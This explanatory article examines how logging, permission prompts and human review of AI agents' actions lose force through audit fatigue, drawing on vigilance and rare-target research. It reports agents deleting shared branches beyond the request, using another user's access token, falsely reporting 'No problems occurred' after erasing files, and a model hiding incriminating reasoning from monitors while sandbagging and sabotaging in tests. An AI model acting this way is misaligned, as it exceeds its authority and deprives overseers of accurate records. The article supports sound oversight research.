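# Audit fatigue and human oversight of AI agents' actions

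## What logging, review and accountability mean

Audit fatigue is a general name for review that loses its effect because there is too much to review. In overseeing AI agents, it covers people who approve requests without examining them, people who stop responding to warnings, and records that nobody opens. Agents run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person can use or ignore. Organisations that use agents often cite approval requests and stored records as evidence that people remain in charge. Whether they do depends on what happens after software records an action and before somebody answers for it.

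### Agents, tool calls and logs

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), written for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan emphasises that agents pursue goals in the world with limited human supervision.

A tool call is one request by an agent to a program or service. In the Model Context Protocol, one standard for connecting language models to other software, a server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines which inputs the tool accepts. The model picks a tool and supplies the inputs, the program in which the model runs sends the request to the server, and the server returns the result for the model to use in its next step. A single task can take a long chain of tool calls.

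Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several cases from that log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches in git, a version-control program, are separate lines of work on the same code. Programmers keep local copies on their own machines, and the team shares remote copies on a server. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

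This is overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Anthropic distinguishes it from an honest mistake, in which an agent misjudges how far an action's effects will spread, for example by assuming a shared branch is its own. The deletion command could be identical in both cases. Anthropic published only an outline of the branch case, so the prompts, alerts and colleagues described from here on are invented for illustration.

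An action log is the stored record of an agent's tool calls, including each call's time, arguments and result, and the identity under which the agent acted. In the branch case, it would hold at least two entries, one for the listing and one for the deletion. The draft Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs, but it only recommends the two usual forms of human oversight, which are that client programs log tool usage for audit and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Laws such as the EU's AI Act, however, require logging for some systems.

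### Three points at which a person can review

A reviewer is the person who judges an agent's action, whether before it happens, while the agent is still running, or afterwards.

A permission prompt asks a person to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a choice of answers, including yes, no, and yes with no further questions about commands of that form. Commands that only read, such as listing files, run without a prompt. In the branch case, the user would probably see no prompt when the agent listed the branches, but would see one when it tried to delete them. This is the best time for a review because nothing has been lost yet, but it is also the most disruptive, because the agent waits and the user has to stop doing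 something else. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving such prompts without examining them.

During the run, monitoring software can alert a person that an action or pattern looks suspicious. Twenty deletions on a shared server within a minute might trigger an alert. Chan gives the example of a monitor that could hold payments above a set amount for the user to review. He says the method works best where a person or program can judge the flagged behaviour quickly, which mostly means behaviour that plainly breaks a rule. When instructions are vague, few actions plainly break them. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts when there are many and most are false.

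Reading the log afterwards cannot prevent the deletion, but it can limit the damage and change the rules for next time. For some harms it is the only chance to respond, because, as Chan points out, people may not recognise an action as harmful until long after it happened. A model can do the first round of review. While Anthropic staff were trying out Claude Opus 4.6, the company used an older model to monitor a sample of about 10% of the new model's actions, then analysed the flagged ones with help from another model. The system card, the report published with the model's release, lists findings from monitoring and staff reports, including a case in which the agent took aggressive action in a git repository and destroyed a user's existing changes. An automated reviewer is a model or rule set that allows, blocks or escalates actions in a person's place. The monitor did only part of that job,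 because it flagged actions that had already happened.

A few numbers can describe how well a human or automated reviewer performs. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 actions, 5 of them harmful, and stops 4 of the harmful actions and 20 of the 995 harmless ones.

- The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 0.5%.
- The miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer lets through, is 1 in 5, or 20%.
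- The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks or flags, is 20 in 995, or about 2%.
- Precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is 4 in 24, or about 17%.

The miss rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody counts the harmful actions that reviewers missed. An organisation can measure it with a seeded test, placing harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the agent's real actions and checking whether reviewers catch them.

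### Accountability

In computer security, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines accountability in one entry as the goal that requires the actions of an entity "to be traced uniquely to that entity". By that definition, a complete log that reliably identifies who or what took each action is almost enough for accountability.

Political scientists define accountability more strictly. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and defend his or her conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but the same relationship is easy to find in a software team. In the branch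 case, the actor might be the user who gave the instruction, and the forum the team that lost its branches. The user explains what he asked for and why he thought the request was clear enough. His colleagues ask whether he read the command before approving it. They then judge his conduct, and he may lose the right to run agents against the shared server.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences, since some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still secure redress.

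Under this definition, a log supplies only material for the account. It can establish that a deletion command ran at 14:02 under a certain user's name, but somebody still has to ask for a justification and somebody has to give one. Bovens likewise argues that transparency in government is a precondition of accountability but not enough for it, because open files do not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen, who breaks accountability down differently, into establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and the reasons for it, and having the means to sanction. A log helps most with the first of these and somewhat with the second.

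Bovens separates accountability, which looks back, from control, which also includes ways of directing conduct in advance. A permission prompt is a form of control because it lets the user block an agent's action, such as a deletion, before it happens. The user's approval becomes part of an account only if someone later asks why they gave it.

Bovens takes the actor to be a person or an organisation. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose, so the last element of the definition, that the actor may face consequences, doesn't apply to it. The actor must then be a person or organisation around the agent. It could be the user, the manager who permitted agents on the shared server, the administrator who wrote the permission rules, or the company that built the agent. Bovens calls the difficulty of choosing among them the problem of many hands,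 because outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, and so whom they can hold to account for it.

### From record to answer

Holding someone accountable for an agent's action takes five steps. Software records the action, a person notices it, understands it and acts on it, and someone answers for it. Each of these steps can fail in the case of the branch deletion.

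Logging fails when an entry omits necessary details or names the wrong person. A log might record the pattern used to delete branches but not the names of the branches that matched it, so the team couldn't tell which ones were gone. Anthropic's system card describes an incident in which the agent, unable to log in to the code-hosting service GitHub, found and used an access token that it knew belonged to another user. A log that identifies people by their tokens would attribute the agent's actions to that user.

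Even a perfect log entry has no effect until someone reviews it. The user may approve the branch deletion without taking it in, which is likely given that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the user had earlier written a rule allowing every git command, the deletion would run in Manual mode without a prompt. Claude Code also saves a rule when a user answers a prompt by telling it not to ask again about a command. The rule applies to future sessions in the same repository, so one hurried reply can prevent a series of later reviews. If nobody has set up an alert for branch deletions either, the first person to notice will be the colleague who returns to the branch and cannot find it.

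Suppose the user does stop to read. He sees a git command with a pattern in it and has to work out whether it reaches the server or only his own machine, which branches the pattern matches, and whether anyone still needs them. He may not be able to tell any of this from the command alone. His own instruction doesn't help much, because "clean up old branches" could mean branches in either place. Deleting stale branches is also a routine chore, so the request doesn't look alarming. When people describe a prompt or a log as oversight, they probably take understanding for granted more often than any other step.

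Acting requires both authority and time. Before the deletion, the user only has to answer no to stop it. Afterwards, somebody has to restore the branches. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible, but a colleague who still has a copy of a branch can often restore it. This becomes less likely as people delete old copies from their machines. A reviewer who notices and understands the entry on Friday still accomplishes nothing if they have no rights on the server or assume that the owner already knows.

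Someone then has to answer for the lost branches. The team may recover them all and skip this step, but it would then miss the chance to discuss the rule that let the command through. If the team does ask who is responsible, the user can say that the agent chose the pattern, the manager that the user approved it, and the vendor that customers set their own permissions, all of which may be true.

If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time whenever the step before it had succeeded, all five would succeed only 59% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. Improving the log makes the first step more likely to succeed and, at best, makes the third somewhat easier.

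### Two claims about complete records

Defenders of complete logging hold that it makes every action attributable and so deters carelessness. According to NIST's glossary, traceability supports non-repudiation (a person cannot credibly deny an action), deterrence, fault isolation, intrusion detection, and recovery and legal action afterwards. None of this requires anyone to read every entry, only that somebody could read any entry once harm has come to light. People who know this have a reason to take care beforehand. Bovens observes the same effect in public life, where many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies to avoid it. Chan adds that deployers can use logs to learn what to monitor in real time and to track effects that build up slowly. Without a record of the branch deletion, the four later steps would have very little to start from.

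Critics reply that records and approval clicks give only the appearance of oversight when there are more than anyone can review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that agents generate intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. Guidelines tell users to audit, review and double-check, but according to the paper the means of doing so are virtually absent. Users must also get their work done while guarding against the agent that is doing it. Chan, who favours logs, concedes that information does not reduce risk without processes for acting on it. Critics also argue that deterrence works on people who choose their actions, whereas in the branch case the user chose four words and the agent chose the command. Fear of being traced might make him phrase the request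 more carefully or read the prompt twice, but only as far as his time and understanding allow. Beyond that, a complete log mainly records that he approved the command.

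## What a log of tool calls records and what it leaves out

If the agent's software keeps a good log, the team that lost its branches might find these eight fields in the entry for the deletion.

| Field | Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | How long the user looked at the command before approving it |
| Session | Session 88, step 14 | What the user asked for, unless the log also stores his instruction |
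| Agent | coding-agent 2.4, instance 7 | Whether another agent passed it the task |
| On behalf of | The user's account | Whether he was at the keyboard |
| Tool | Shell | Almost everything, since a shell can run any program |
| Arguments | A command deleting all remote branches whose names begin with "feature/" | Which branches matched |
| Permission | Approved at a prompt | Whether he understood the command |
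| Result | Success | What the server no longer holds |

Commercial agents spread these fields over several linked records. Claude Code can export one event for the permission decision and another for the result. The first shows whether the user approved the call or the software did so automatically, and the second gives the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, and how long it took. According to Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, every event also has a user identity, a session identifier and a sequence number, so an investigator can put the events back in order. In Cowork, a related product, Anthropic also logs the automated reviewer's verdict.

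Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes an optional trace that times the wait for permission separately from the execution. A reviewer could use it to find approvals that came half a second after the prompt appeared. By default, Claude Code's traces omit the user's instructions, the details of tool inputs and the content that tools return, and an administrator has to switch each of them on. Without them, a reviewer would probably learn that a shell command ran at 14:02 but not which command. Claude Code also truncates long values at 60 KB, and it stores no output for a call that ends in an error, although the trace still marks the failure.

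Draft standards have a similar gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but omit the arguments that determine what the action does, such as the recipient of an email.

### The agent's name and the user's

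The easiest way to let an agent work on a server is to give it the user's own credential, the token or key that identifies the user to the server. If the agent deletes something, the server records the deletion under the user's name alone. Auth0 warns of such misattribution in *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*. Colleagues may blame the user for a deletion pattern that the agent chose, and a user who typed a destructive command can blame the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) treats broad, permanent keys as equally destructive to accountability.

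Delegated identity is the usual way to let a log show both the agent and the user it acted for. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, and receives a new token that identifies the user in one field (usually "sub", for subject) and the agent in another ("act", for actor). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts acting on a user's behalf in this way with impersonating the user. With the new token, a git server can record that instance 7 of a coding agent deleted branches for a particular user. The server still can't record what the user asked for, because the token covers what the agent may do, while the instruction stays in the conversation.

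Some products have no single user to record. In Anthropic's Claude Tag, members of a channel share a session that runs under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who made the request. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list agents that serve several people as one way organisations lose track of who authorised an action. They consider the technology for preventing this mature, so the remaining work is mostly setting it up.

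Attribution becomes harder when one agent hands part of a task to another. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how each handoff can add another actor to the token, nested inside the last, so that the server receives the whole chain of names. Claude Code similarly nests a subagent's calls beneath the call that started it. However, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

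Even a full list of the agents involved may not show which one caused the harm. According to Reid and colleagues, the record of the chain may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from several individually reasonable actions. Suppose one agent lists branches with no changes for 60 days, another confirms that no open task mentions them, and the agent named in the log deletes them. Each did roughly what it should have done, but nobody checked whether 60 days was long enough.

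Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it. In a log of tool calls, Claude Sonnet would appear as the creator of the file. But o3 invented the list in a remark, which could easily be missing from such a log.

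### A recorder outside the agent

Most agent logs come from the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. A bug or an intruder in the harness can therefore corrupt both the action and the record of it. When the agent runs shell commands with its user's privileges, as it often does, it can also overwrite any log file that the user can.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. It also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one similar reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. SWE-agent didn't carry out the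 rejected calls, so the gaps hide no damage, but they would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. Among the study's 365 unaltered records, the researchers counted 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 records, then asked models and human annotators whether each record was genuine. The model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Three human annotators judged each copy, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

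The researchers then kept a second record at the two points that no harness can avoid, its exchanges with the model and its actions on the computer. On a fresh set of runs, a program that compared the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers made these alterations themselves, in their own sandbox, so a determined attacker might do better, but the program still did much better than the readers. Giving model readers the second record did not help them name the fault in a run, so the gain came from the mechanical comparison.

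In a company, the second record can come from a system that the action has to pass through. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email with an attachment, the agent's log contains a confirmation made in the chat interface under a user's account. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorization server, which issues and logs permissions, has no record of a permission for that email, although the firm's policy requires one. If the server's log is complete, this one email shows that the firm's claim is false. An auditor with only the agent's log might have counted the confirmation as an approval.

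### Hash chains

A separate recorder helps less if somebody can quietly edit its file later. Hash chaining makes such edits visible. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a one-character change to the text produces a different code. For each log entry $e_i$ the recorder computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

where the double bar means joining two texts end to end. Each code depends on the current entry and, through the previous code, on every entry before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which the word GENESIS stands in for the missing code before the first entry. With invented codes of four characters, the branch case might look like this.

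| i | Entry | Text that goes into H | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent lists remote branches | GENESIS + entry 1 | 3f9a |
| 2 | User approves deletion | 3f9a + entry 2 | b210 |
| 3 | Agent deletes branches | b210 + entry 3 | 77ce |

Suppose the user later changes entry 2 to "Rule approves deletion". The altered text gives a different code, say e8d4, and a verification program reports a mismatch at entry 2. If he replaces b210 with e8d4, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because 77ce depends on b210. Recomputing the last code as well makes the chain consistent again. He could also delete entry 3, which leaves a valid chain of two entries.

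To catch either trick, somebody needs a copy of 77ce stored where he cannot reach it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that supplies its latest code for storage in an outside medium where entries can be added but not changed. If the organisation that runs the agent keeps the log and all the copies, outsiders still have to trust that organisation, a limit that *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges for logs of this kind.

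Checking a log's hash chain against an outside copy reveals any change made to the earlier entries since the recorder made the copy, but it can't show that the entries were true when they were written. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and then made it falsify its record as it ran. The harness omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified in all 28.

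A hash chain can't show that the log is complete either, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no broken link. Zhao takes this distinction from financial auditing, where auditors check separately that recorded events happened and that the books contain every event. An intact chain also isn't evidence that anyone has read the log, because opening a file doesn't change its hash.

### Commands and their effects

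A log entry can be accurate, complete and unaltered and still reveal little about what happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py". Many Python projects have a setup script of that name, so the command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains at that moment. The logged command is the same whether the script installs a package or deletes a home directory. To tell which it did, an investigator needs the script as it was when it ran, and the agent may have rewritten it since.

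Many commands can have the same effect, so someone who searches the log for "rm", the usual Unix command for deleting files, will miss deletions that an agent made with "unlink" or Python's delete function.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues accounted for 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define a set of labels for the causes. An agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined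 the definitions.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. The researchers labelled 80 of these as auto-approved, typically because the user had switched prompts off, and 31 as uninformative approvals, where the prompt showed a command but not its effects. These add up to 111, so at least six reports carry both labels. A report would fit both if the user gave lasting approval to a command they couldn't interpret. The wider causes also overlap, since the model was a factor in 168 of the 290 reports and the harness in 218.

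People chose to publish these reports, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the study can't show how often agents damage files or how often review fails. It is better evidence of what the failures look like. In 40% of the reports where recoverability was known, the damage couldn't be fully reversed. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of reports and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A log that takes its result field from the agent's summary would include the same false statement.

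Git records some effects, but it misses files outside the repository and files users have told it to ignore, which are often sensitive. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a filesystem that records which files each command changes. This filesystem would help little in the branch case, because the deletion happened on a remote server.

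### Written reasoning

None of the eight fields records the reason for the action. Many agents write out their reasoning (their "chain of thought") before they act, and AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends logging a "decision rationale". In the branch case, the agent might have written that the user probably meant the remote branches, since the local ones were recent. No other field would show that assumption. Knowing it would also help the team decide whether the agent had overreached or made an honest mistake.

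Reid and colleagues count an agent's written reasoning among the best tools for understanding its decisions. The model uses the text as a scratch pad, and for some tasks it cannot reach the answer without writing certain things down. They also warn that a model may act on a different strategy from the one it writes, and that monitoring its reasoning may put pressure on it to disguise what it writes. A record of reasoning can also be false simply because it includes text the model never wrote. When Dai and colleagues had a harness insert such a sentence, one model reader quoted it as the agent's own report in all 14 runs.

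OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, states that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include such information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

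OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, that it has seen no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in its alignment evaluations. It still concludes that auditors need other methods in addition to reading the chain of thought. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more worried about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take Astra's new architecture further until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Incriminating reasoning in a log is still valuable, but its absence is now weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

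### What products show and what full logging costs

Many users see far less detail than the entry at the start of this section. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agent products as of 31 December 2025. Ten provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Six show summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool calls, and twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers and ran no tests, so some products may record more than the index lists. For many of the enterprise products, they couldn't tell whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

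Six of the 30 agent products identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, so a site's log may show what looks like a human visitor. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that a site can verify where they came from.

Recording everything creates a privacy risk. Tool calls can contain passwords, access keys and customer records, and an agent may repeat them in its reasoning. AWS advises organisations to remove personal data before the log reaches storage, because afterwards every access to the log becomes a data-protection concern. But removing the arguments to protect a customer also removes the field that an investigator is likely to need most. *aiAuthZ* describes a partial solution, in which the hash chain covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself. The operator can then make old content permanently unreadable without breaking the chain,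 although only the decision and its outcome remain readable.

Logs can take up a lot of storage because one session can run to hundreds of steps. If an organisation ran 1,000 sessions a day with 300 calls each, and stored 60 KB per call, its log would grow by 18 GB a day, or about 6.6 TB a year. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on legal requirements. If investigators learn of harm four months later, they may have only the compliance logs, which will help only if someone chose in advance to include the fields they need.

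A log is easier to search when every entry has the same named fields, as AWS recommends. A team can then find every deletion command under one user's name with a single query, while with free text it would have to guess how the entries were worded. Neither format shows a deletion inside a script with a harmless name.

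## Why people miss rare problems among many alerts

Even with a complete log and well-placed alerts, somebody has to pick out the harmful action among the harmless ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, mainly with radar observers, radiologists and baggage screeners, and have found that trained people often do it badly even when they try hard. Their mistakes have different causes, which call for different remedies. Most of the experiments did not involve AI agents, so how well a finding applies to reviewing agents' actions depends on how similar the tasks are.

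### Attention fades during a watch

During World War II, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. According to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, despite extensive training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

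Mackworth published his clock test in 1948. As Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between.

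Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered completely. Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. In one condition, participants had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. This made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, and Mackworth told participants to expect more signals there, but this had no effect.

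In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the telephone call as an interruption. They report that interruptions and feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. The interruption therefore probably mattered more than the message. If so, companies shouldn't expect much from reminding reviewers to stay vigilant.

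Later experiments confirmed the decline and timed it more closely. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

People detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest in the gaps. An agent that makes a burst of tool calls, stops while a program runs and then makes another burst would create both problems for anyone watching it live.

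Evidence on more complex tasks is mixed. In one experiment, people monitored three displays at once, and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In several others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. A reviewer whose performance stays steady all afternoon may therefore have been missing problems from the start.

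Researchers have long disagreed about what declines. Since the early 1960s, they have used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) from how much evidence the person wants before reporting one (the criterion). If $H$ is the share of targets that the person reports and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

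where $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means more reluctance to report anything.

Two experiments published in 1963 reached different conclusions about why observers miss more signals as a watch goes on. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect it. Klein and Feltmate suggest that observers might instead stop attending for part of the watch because they look away, doze or daydream. They point out that such gaps are hard to tell apart from a mixture of the other two changes.

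*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) describes more recent work that tried to separate all three. One study linked the decline to each of them, but later studies with the same method found only reluctance and lapses of attention to be robust predictors. On that evidence, a reviewer late in a session could probably still recognise a dangerous command if somebody pointed to it, but would be slower to object to a doubtful one and might not take in some commands at all.

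### People miss more when targets are rare

Mackworth's skips lasted only a moment, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, and a log entry stays for as long as the reviewer likes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. One might reasonably expect people who can take their time to find rare targets about as often as common ones.

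People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Prevalence, the share of displays that contain a target, corresponds to the base rate of problems in agent oversight.

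Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists at work for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), because volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with invented patient names, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case was out of place. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study.

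The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were all detectable, since all six laboratory readers found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The images also carried marks from cancer-detection software, which evidently did not prevent the misses.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They argue that motivation can't explain the gap, since radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be almost impossible to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal images.

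The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The formulas above give a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8. But the difference in sensitivity is weak evidence that rarity makes people worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, because there were only 50 cases of each kind and the conditions were so different.

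*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became more inclined to answer "absent", with their decision criterion shifting by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was there, barely changed (0.13 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero). There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. The average shift is therefore probably overestimated, though the error would have to be very large for there to be no effect.

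Evans and colleagues consider this reluctance sensible in most of life. Someone who sees a light in the sky is usually right to conclude that it isn't a flying saucer. Likewise, a reviewer who has seen several hundred harmless git commands is usually right to assume the next one is harmless. The habit is harmful when a single miss is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening or the review of an irreversible deletion.

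Most of the experiments used prevalences of 2% to 5%, but many real problems are rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players apparently adjusted to the frequency of each kind of item separately. A person reviewing an agent's actions may therefore reliably catch wrong file paths, which appear every day, but miss the agent using a colleague's access token, which happens once a year.

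Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback usually confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, they do the opposite and count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare. Someone who approves an agent's actions gets a kind of feedback, because the task carries on normally after nearly every approval, while they may learn of a harmful one months later or never. This resembles the condition with the larger shift, although the meta-analysis included only visual search experiments, none of which involved approving actions.

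Another explanation emphasizes lapses of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often participants' minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. Both accounts could be partly right, because a person who expects to find nothing has less reason to concentrate on the search.

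The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the long stretches when targets were rare. Searchers then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

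### Repeated warnings become routine

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly without consequence, as when people stop hearing a ticking clock. According to Klein and Feltmate, early theorists used habituation, among other ideas from research on animal learning, to explain Mackworth's results. But habituation doesn't require a long monitoring session. Someone who sees the same warning twice a day for a year can habituate to it without ever being tired.

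Users are likely to get into the habit of only glancing at security warnings and permission prompts because they look alike. A prompt to run the test suite has the same layout and buttons as a prompt to delete branches on a shared server, and only one line of text differs. Users also give the same answer nearly every time, so the hand movement can become habitual too.

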